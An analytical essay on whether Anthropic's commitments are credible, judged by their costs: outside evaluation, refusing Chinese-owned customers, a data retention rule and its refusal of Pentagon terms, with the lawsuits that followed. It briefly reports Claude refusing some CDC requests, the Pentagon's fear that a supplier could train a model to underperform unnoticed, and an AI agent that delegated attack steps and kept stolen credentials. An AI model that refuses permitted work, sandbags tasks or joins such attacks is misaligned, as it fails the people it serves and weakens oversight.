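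Anthropic has kept the part of the pledge that has come due. An evaluator has started work with access close to what Amodei described, and METR has confirmed that it will report on the evaluation. It will take years to establish whether the access is permanent. Because hosting METR has a continuing cost, it is an instalment cost in Quek's scheme.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would go ahead with the embedded evaluators alone, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. Embedding six people costs much less than slowing down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed requiring developers to use at least one qualified independent evaluator. Such laws would make the arrangement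 harder to abandon, but would also impose its costs on Anthropic's competitors.

### What outside evaluation costs

Delay could be the largest cost of outside evaluation. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

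Anthropic's revenue grew by a little over $5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If all that growth had come from new models and each had arrived a week late, Anthropic would have earned about $400 million less in the third quarter. A delay to one model would cost less, since many customers would keep using the previous one. But the evaluations described here mostly began after release, so any delay they caused probably cost close to nothing.

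Staff time costs little by comparison. If supporting the six METR employees took the time of three Anthropic employees at $1 million a year each, it would cost $3 million a year, or about 23 minutes of third-quarter revenue.

The risk of a leak is harder to price. A 1% annual chance of losing secrets worth $1 billion would add an expected cost of $10 million a year, but both figures are guesses. Anthropic reduces the risk by withholding its most valuable technical details. But it earlier tried to control publication, which suggests it thought the risk was real. Giving up a veto is therefore better evidence of its reliability than the announcement in September.

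Outside evaluation has also embarrassed Anthropic. METR's criticism of the February report gave opponents an independent source to cite, and Anthropic can't easily dismiss an evaluator it chose. But the company also benefits because it can say that METR checks its work, and a favourable review is worth more because METR sometimes criticises it. The net burden of all this evaluation has probably been small so far.

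### Whether a bad finding can change a release

None of these cases shows that Anthropic postponed a release because of an outside evaluator. Anthropic changed Opus 4 after Apollo tested it, but says its own staff had already found the problem. METR's reviews led to revised reports but not to changes in the models. These cases are good evidence that Anthropic listens to criticism of its reasoning, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could make it hold back a product.

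Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluation may face a harder test. In a November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow this down. METR said that some of the redacted findings were among those that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

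Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for automated research. The company could reasonably dispute this. METR's range extends well below a doubling, and the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly, which may not match METR's baseline. Anthropic also has to judge whether the trend is likely to accelerate further.

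But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it has a reason to say no. If it says yes and then leaves important evidence out of its next risk report, due by 14 February 2027, the external review will be compulsory for the first time.

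## Customers refused and conditions imposed on use

Anthropic loses revenue when it turns away paying customers, while hosting a few evaluators costs it very little. The clearest cases are its refusals to serve Chinese-owned companies. In 2026 it also imposed a condition on business customers of its most capable models, knowing the condition would be unpopular, but dropped much of it within three months.

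### The ownership rule

Before September 2025, Anthropic's restrictions depended mainly on where a customer was located. It refused companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted. But a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, and buy access to Claude there.

Anthropic closed this gap on 4 September 2025. According to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it now refuses any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever that organisation operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those jurisdictions. If a Chinese company owns all of a Cayman Islands holding company that owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore, the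 software firm can't use Claude.

Owning more than 50% of a firm is only one example of control, so Anthropic could also refuse a firm in which a Chinese company holds 40% and appoints most of the board. Anthropic would probably allow a start-up that began in China but moved its headquarters to Singapore and has mostly American shareholders.

According to The Decoder, the Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the rule might affect. The rule also applies to organisations that get Claude through a cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude and usually know more about those customers than Anthropic does, so Anthropic probably depends on them to find out who owns a customer. Outsiders can't see how thoroughly the providers check.

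### Hundreds of millions of dollars

The estimates of what this cost come from Anthropic itself. When it announced the rule, an unnamed executive told the Financial Times that it would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". On 26 February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon over restrictions on military use, Amodei said in a public statement that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

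The two figures are roughly consistent, but they aren't independent, and neither came with a time period or a calculation. Amodei also had reason to choose the more impressive wording, because he was trying to show that Anthropic had made sacrifices for national security. No audited figure is known. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists the main China-related disclosures in Anthropic's share prospectus, and revenue lost to the ownership rule isn't among them.

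A reasonable range is $100 million to $500 million a year. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate in August 2025 was $5 billion.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost per year | $100 million | $500 million |
| Share of the August 2025 run rate | 2% | 10% |
| Time Anthropic took to earn it at that rate | About 1 week | About 5 weeks |
| Annual loss by July 2026 if these customers had grown as fast as the company | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion |

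If Amodei meant the total lost between September and his statement, $500 million would be about 9% of Anthropic's revenue over those months, so the high case would hardly change. The last row is much less certain. Chinese companies had good models of their own to switch to, and for that reason Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on AI, told the news agency AFP in September 2025 that the immediate commercial effect might be modest. Washington might also have stopped the sales anyway.

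Lost revenue also overstates lost profit. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, much more than its revenue that year, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Much of that went on training models, but serving customers was expensive too. If serving the refused companies would have used up half the revenue from them, the rule cost Anthropic between $50 million and $250 million a year in profit. It may have cost less if Anthropic was short of computing capacity and could sell the freed capacity to other customers.

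Even the low case is hundreds of times larger than the published bounty payments. The executive's estimate also shows that Anthropic expected the loss when it adopted the rule.

### Fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had been copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of them, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000.

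Much of this traffic went through proxy services, which resell access to Claude without permission. These services spread requests across many accounts and mixed them with ordinary use, so blocking one account achieved little. Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, as many as a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks.

The report shows that Anthropic looks for this kind of evasion and is willing to name the companies it holds responsible. It also shows that determined users could get around the restrictions for long enough to collect millions of answers. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using its own evidence, including internet addresses and account details, and outsiders can't examine most of that evidence.

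But the report is a poor test of the ownership rule. The three companies are based in China, so the older ban already covered them, and a company that opens accounts under false names can also lie about its owners. The new rule mainly affects companies that buy openly, such as subsidiaries of Chinese groups. Those were also the customers likely to pay large bills. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic enforces the rule against them, because it hasn't published how many such accounts it has closed or turned down.

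Evasion continued to concern Anthropic after February. Zhou reports that Anthropic said in its October prospectus that third parties had tried to copy its models and might keep trying. It also admitted that its measures for complying with US export controls hadn't always worked and that third parties had got around its controls, and said it had voluntarily reported some failures to comply. These admissions concern legal restrictions more than the ownership rule, but Anthropic relies on similar checks for both.

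### Security, competition, law and politics

Anthropic's main stated reason for the rule was security. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and Anthropic argued that a subsidiary abroad would find this pressure hard to resist. That is a plausible concern about a company that gives Claude access to sensitive work. The rule does much less against hackers, because an ownership check is unlikely to stop a group that has good reason to hide who it is. The month Anthropic introduced the rule, it found what it believes was a Chinese state-supported group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 targets.

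The rule also protects Anthropic from competitors, as Anthropic acknowledged when it warned that Chinese companies could use distillation to improve their own models and then compete with American ones. Copying is cheap. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per exchange, 16 million exchanges would have brought in $1.6 million, far less than the cost of developing a leading model. Even a company with no interest in safety would want to turn that business away.

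The breadth of the rule is hard to explain as protection from copying, though. Anthropic could have refused only AI developers and their affiliates, but it also refused Chinese-owned banks, retailers and manufacturers, most of which were never going to build a rival to Claude. A narrower rule would have been easier to evade, since a large group can pass Claude's answers from one subsidiary to another, but Anthropic would have kept more revenue.

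Legal caution is a weaker explanation for the refusal. According to Zhou, the prospectus still described a US ban on serving customers associated with China as a future possibility. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 already restricted transfers of certain data to parties with Chinese connections, but refusing to sell to them goes much further. Anthropic may have been preparing for stricter laws, in which case it gave up revenue it expected to lose eventually.

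The rule also suited Anthropic's politics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) points out that Amodei had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek released an advanced model. Anthropic repeated its support for export controls in the announcement. Selling Claude to Chinese companies' subsidiaries would have been awkward while Anthropic was asking Washington to keep chips from those companies, and Anthropic wanted to keep the US government as a customer.

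All of these motives probably played some part. Cook told AFP that no major US AI company had previously imposed a formal, public ban of this kind, so competitors under similar pressure hadn't found it worth doing. If 60% of reliable companies and 35% of unreliable ones would have adopted the rule in Anthropic's position, a reader who started at even odds would be about 63% confident that Anthropic is reliable. Both percentages are guesses. Anthropic hadn't promised the rule beforehand, so adopting it is better evidence of what the company values than of whether it keeps its word.

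### Money from the Gulf

A little over six weeks before the ownership rule, Wired published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that he wasn't thrilled that this would probably enrich "dictators", but that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier of AI without access to that money.

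Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced on 2 September 2025. Two days later, Anthropic barred Chinese-owned customers on the grounds that AI should serve democratic interests.

Amodei argued in defence that a purely financial investor gets a return without gaining control over the technology. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because whoever controls the hardware has real power over the technology. On that reading, the two decisions are consistent with each other and with the ownership rule, since Anthropic refuses companies controlled by an unsupported jurisdiction but has no rule against a minority shareholder from an authoritarian state. But large investors can gain influence without votes, especially if a company expects to need their money again, and Amodei acknowledged that risk.

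Anthropic doesn't appear to have publicly promised to refuse Gulf money, so it broke no commitment, but the memo is still evidence about the limits of its principles. Anthropic was willing to lose perhaps 2% to 10% of its revenue to keep Claude from Chinese-owned companies, but Amodei gave up a principle when he thought it threatened the company's ability to compete at all. Anthropic would probably treat an expensive safety promise similarly if its leaders came to believe that keeping it would leave the company unable to compete.

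### Data retention for Claude Fable 5

Many large businesses buy AI under a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms value this because they handle confidential information. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it stopped offering such agreements for those models. It would keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, then delete them unless it needed them for a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them.

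The change applied only to organisations that already had zero retention, whether they bought from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic already kept the conversations of people on its consumer plans. Businesses could keep using older Claude models on their existing terms. Anthropic said it wouldn't train its models on the retained data.

The purpose was to catch misuse that isn't visible in a single request. An attacker can ask Claude to list the computers on a network, then explain an error message, then write a short script, and each request may look innocent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated parts of the attack to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards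 with our customers* (2026) adds that criminals sometimes use a legitimate customer's stolen credentials, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Such monitoring could also benefit Anthropic commercially by helping it find companies that are copying Claude.

Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic acknowledged customers would dislike the policy and that it could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. They didn't, and in August OpenAI announced zero retention for its own advanced models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

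On 1 September, 84 days after introducing its data retention requirement, Anthropic said that eligible customers could have zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until a replacement system was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses had complained that they couldn't easily use the models with sensitive information. Fable 5 had been offline for 19 of the 84 days because of the export controls, so Anthropic bore the commercial cost of the policy for only about nine weeks.

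The value of the lost sales is not known. If the policy reduced revenue by 1% between 1 July, when Fable 5 returned, and 1 September, it cost about $114 million. A 5% reduction would have cost about $570 million. Customers who chose an older Claude model instead of a competitor's would have reduced the loss.

The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta on 23 November. It works like this:

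1. The customer keeps its prompts and answers for 30 days in its own cloud storage and holds the encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, occasionally scans the stored data for about 15 minutes, looking for patterns across requests.
3. If it finds a possible attack, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic.
4. The customer can examine the conversations and decide what to do. Anthropic's staff can't read them.

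This preserves much of the safety benefit when an outsider steals a customer's credentials or an AI agent exceeds its instructions, because the customer wants to stop the problem. It's less useful when the customer is the attacker. Under the June policy Anthropic could have investigated the conversations, whereas now it has to act on an alert without seeing them.

Eligible customers could also use zero retention for 83 days before the beta began. Anthropic still screened their individual requests, but it had introduced the June policy because it thought such screening was not enough for models this capable. It had said it would keep data from future frontier models too, but Fable 5.1 was an exception from its first day.

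## Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic gave up much of its data retention rule within three months of introducing it. Earlier in 2026, it had been much firmer with a more powerful customer, the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War). When Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon cancelled an agreement worth up to $200 million. The government also declared Anthropic a risk to national security and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

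### What the Pentagon had already accepted

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into more of its work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the relationship and sets out the facts that the two sides did not dispute.

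By January 2026, Anthropic's separate usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial policy and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew about both restrictions when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon didn't object to the restrictions when it began using Claude Gov.

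Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions, so it was relying on the Pentagon to honour the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

This limits what the restrictions could achieve, but they could still discourage prohibited uses. A government lawyer could cite the contract when advising against a use it prohibited, and an official who ignored it would risk a public scandal. The contract also makes the episode easier to judge, because the court record shows what Anthropic's terms were before anyone asked it to change them.

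### From "all lawful uses" to an ultimatum

In September 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations. He argued that existing law didn't anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. For example, the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine millions of them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A clause that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow this kind of surveillance.

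His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses, and thought weapons able to choose and attack targets without human involvement might one day be essential. But he didn't think AI was reliable enough for them yet, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable.

Anthropic may also have been willing to make exceptions. According to Michael, its leaders said in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted to approve military operations. These accounts could both be true if Anthropic meant the offer as a concession and Michael heard it as a demand for a veto. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic wanted to keep the restrictions in the contract but didn't regard them as absolute.

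On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other federal agency. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

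Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He listed the threats and pointed out that two contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand, but would help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

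### The order and the two designations

President Trump responded on social media about an hour before the deadline, directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

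The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March and were much narrower. They designated the company under two laws, both of which concern what the Pentagon buys, directly or through contractors. The next day, Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the vast majority of them were unaffected. He wrote that even a defence contractor could keep using Claude for work unrelated to its Pentagon contracts.

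The two sides were still negotiating after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here" and attached new contract language, but they didn't reach a deal. Anthropic said the talks were partly about ways to serve the Pentagon that respected its two restrictions, so there is no sign that it was about to abandon them.

### Why two courts disagreed

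Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws send challenges to different places. They are similar, but they define a supply chain risk differently:

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
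| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a system, or maliciously add unwanted functions | Any of these, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the supplier can do beforehand | The law gives it no right to respond | It has 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

Lin blocked the first designation and the President's order on 26 March, then ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims in August. She found that § 3252 was about secret attacks on military systems, which are nothing like an open argument over contract terms. The government had also skipped steps required by law and by its own regulations. For example, the Pentagon's intelligence chief should have assessed the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

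She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, which violates the First Amendment. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his assessment as a reason its risk level had risen. The government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. It had considered declaring Claude essential, kept using it, continued to negotiate and later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's most capable model.

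The D.C. Circuit had seemed more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

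Those two judges formed the majority in September. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, they read § 4713 as covering a supplier with no hostile intent. They thought Anthropic's training of Claude could itself restrict military operations, even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. They accepted that the Pentagon hadn't given Anthropic the required notice, but considered the mistake harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

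The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement, and the majority in Washington said it was distinguishing Lin's decision rather than rejecting it. But the two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the majority thought it was reacting to the company's refusal of a contract term, not to its advocacy.

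That disagreement affects how we should interpret Anthropic's losses. If the D.C. Circuit is right, they all came from keeping its two restrictions. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have lost only the contract by refusing quietly, and the rest of its losses came from defending its position in public. Anthropic stood by a principle at a loss in either case, but its total losses directly measure what it gave up to keep the restrictions only if the D.C. Circuit is right.

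The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own contracts but can't enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. Lin's judgment also still blocks the President's order to other agencies. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in mid-November.

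### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses its tools. Congress passes the laws that govern surveillance and weapons, and voters can remove a president whose policies they dislike, but they can't remove Amodei. If every supplier could add its own restrictions to the law, the military would have to obey dozens of private policies written by people with no responsibility for winning a war. Those policies could also conflict with one another or change at short notice.

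In practice, if Michael's account of the December meeting is right, a commander facing an unexpected attack might have to phone Anthropic before using a system the military had already paid for. Even if Anthropic always said yes, people could die because of the delay. The Pentagon also worried about what Anthropic might prohibit next. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

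The Pentagon could point to two incidents. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests, which is a worrying flaw in a tool for public health emergencies. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody has identified anything the company did to stop it.

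The technical argument is that nobody fully understands why a model behaves as it does. A supplier that disapproved of the Pentagon's plans could train the next version of Claude to perform slightly worse at certain tasks, and testers might not notice. Cancelling Anthropic's own contract wouldn't remove the danger, because other contractors build Claude into what they sell to the military. According to Swingle, the department didn't choose a milder measure because it had to act quickly.

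Much of this is a good reason to buy from someone else. Anthropic accepted from the beginning that the Pentagon could do that, and so did Lin. An organisation that has to plan for emergencies can reasonably want a supplier that imposes no conditions, even if another supplier's conditions are wise.

Possible sabotage is a weaker justification for calling Anthropic a threat. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart. Anthropic also seems an unlikely saboteur. As it argued in Washington, a company that planned to undermine the military would have quietly accepted the contract. The urgency is hard to believe too, since Hegseth wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months.

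It is also unclear whether the two restrictions had hindered anyone. Amodei said he knew of no case in which they had. In April the military confirmed that it was using advanced AI in the conflict with Iran but said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. That kind of use appears compatible with Anthropic's terms. The dispute was mostly about the Pentagon's freedom to use Anthropic's AI in other ways later, which Anthropic refused to grant in advance.

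### What the refusal cost

The lost contract was small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion by 3 March, a rate at which it earned $200 million in less than four days. The loss was less than $200 million, because that was the contract's maximum value and about a third of its two-year term had already passed.

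The designations put much more at risk. In a court declaration, chief financial officer Krishna Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue depended on work for the Pentagon alone. He thought the total loss could be "multiple billions of dollars" if customers interpreted the government's threats broadly, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that a lawyer for Anthropic gave a judge a similar range, from hundreds of millions to billions.

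Using round figures for Rao's two estimates, the possible losses compare with revenue like this:

| What Anthropic might lose | Assumed annual loss | Share of the March run rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement only | $100 million | 0.5% |
| All work connected with the Pentagon | $500 million | 2.6% |
| Many other customers too | $3 billion | 16% |

Anthropic had a reason to make these numbers large, because to get an emergency order it had to persuade a judge that it would suffer serious harm without one. But Rao gave his estimates in a court declaration, where a deliberate exaggeration could have had serious consequences for him. Some of the harm had also already begun. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion, and one partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work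 with the Food and Drug Administration.

Federal agencies moved faster, and within days the Treasury, the State Department and the agency that runs the government's central purchasing system began removing Anthropic's products. Associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, contractors had to certify that they weren't using Claude and some rebuilt internal software around other models.

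It is not known how much revenue Anthropic lost. Lin's injunction came 27 days after the President's order, before most customers had to make a permanent choice, and it prevented much of the damage Rao had warned about. The second designation stayed in force throughout, so the loss of Pentagon work is more certain. An estimate of $100 million to $1 billion in total lost revenue for 2026 seems reasonable. Most of the uncertainty comes from customers who would have signed or expanded a contract but quietly chose not to.

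Other consequences for Anthropic are harder to quantify. It offered to supply its models to the Pentagon at a nominal price during the transition, with support from its engineers, so it went on serving a customer that had just labeled it a security risk. It also had to fight two lawsuits against the federal government. The dispute was still worrying investors eight months later. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Customers might delay their purchases, buy elsewhere or demand additional protection in their contracts.

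Anthropic's warning in the prospectus that customers might stay away makes its similar claim in court more credible, because its incentives had changed. In March it wanted a judge to believe that the harm was severe, but in October it wanted investors to buy its shares, though it could also face lawsuits if it hid a serious risk from them. The prospectus isn't evidence that many customers did stay away.

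### Growth and goodwill

Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but that doesn't show that the refusal cost it nothing. Most of the growth came from demand for its models, which was already strong before the dispute. Its revenue run rate had more than doubled between the end of 2025 and 3 March, when customers had hardly had time to react to the President's order.

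Measuring the cost requires knowing how much Anthropic would have earned if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. If its revenue in the second and third quarters would have been 3% higher, the refusal cost about $860 million in those six months. Nobody could have detected that loss from the published figures, because it would only have lowered revenue growth between the first and second quarters from 154% to 147%.

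The refusal might also have brought in some business. Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, and defying the Pentagon was a memorable advertisement for that. Customers outside the United States may have been reassured to see it resist its own government. Other customers may have seen a company in open conflict with the President as a risky supplier. There is no reliable way to separate these effects from each other or from the appeal of Anthropic's models.

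There is slightly better evidence of goodwill among potential recruits. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and 38 people working in AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers. Leading AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so even a slight advantage in hiring them could be worth a lot. But signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs, and it doesn't show how many people joined Anthropic or stayed there because of the dispute.

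Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations, and this is probably partly true. Amodei published an essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, then discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. He must have known that some readers would admire the company for its position. Any benefit Anthropic expected from the publicity makes its refusal less of a sacrifice. But a less confrontational statement could have won it much of the same admiration, and a company interested only in its image would have had good reason to stop before the President became involved.

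### What Anthropic could foresee

Anthropic knew on 26 February that it would probably lose the Pentagon's business. It also knew about the supply chain threat, which Amodei described in his statement. Hegseth had told the company that he would cut it off from other agencies and from companies affiliated with the Pentagon. Little of what the government did over the next week went beyond his threats.

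Anthropic couldn't know whether he meant it. The government had never publicly used either law against an American company, and some of the threats looked illegal. The government's lawyers later admitted that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. A well-advised company could have predicted this and expected a court to intervene. It might also have guessed that the Pentagon was bluffing, since the military was relying on Claude and had just praised it.

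A rough calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 50% chance that the Pentagon would only cancel the agreement, a 40% chance that it would lose all its Pentagon-related work and a 10% chance that many other customers would leave too. With the losses in the table above, the expected cost is:

(0.5 × $100 million) + (0.4 × $500 million) + (0.1 × $3 billion) = $550 million

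That is about 3% of Anthropic's annual run rate, near the low end of what it may have given up by refusing Chinese-owned customers. The probabilities are invented, but more than half of the expected cost comes from the least likely outcome, so the estimate depends mainly on how seriously Anthropic took the possibility that its other customers would panic. Anthropic also had to consider the risk that the government would find new ways to hurt it, which is hard to price and would worry most boards of directors.

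It is also unclear whether Anthropic could have avoided the penalty. The government later told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin treated this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February wouldn't have saved the company. If so, part of the cost had little to do with the two restrictions. Amodei similarly suggested in a memo to staff that the administration disliked Anthropic for failing to support Trump and for supporting AI regulation. The memo leaked on 4 March, and he apologised for its tone.

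But the decision is evidence of what Anthropic believed at the time. Hegseth had told the company to accept or be punished, and it had no reason to think that accepting would be useless. It expected to be punished for refusing and refused anyway. Refusing publicly also tied its hands in Fearon's sense, because dropping the restrictions a week later would have humiliated it in front of its customers and staff.

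### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

Hegseth's January order applied to every AI company, so OpenAI, Google and xAI faced the same demand. He told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. This implies the other companies were willing to accept the clause, though he was trying to pressure Anthropic and had reason to make it seem isolated. Anthropic is the only one of the four that the government punished for refusing.

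OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the government cut Anthropic off. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". With this kind of limit, a company would try to build a system that won't perform a certain use, for example by adding software that screens requests, rather than forbid the use in the contract as Anthropic did. That could be more effective than a contractual promise because it doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation, but it could be useless if the company has to remove the screening whenever the customer says a request is lawful.

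Amodei took the second view. In the leaked memo he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was angry and describing a competitor, so the memo isn't good evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. If he was wrong and OpenAI did secure meaningful protections, Anthropic might have been able to protect the public just as well while losing much less. Its refusal would still show determination, but less skill at negotiating.

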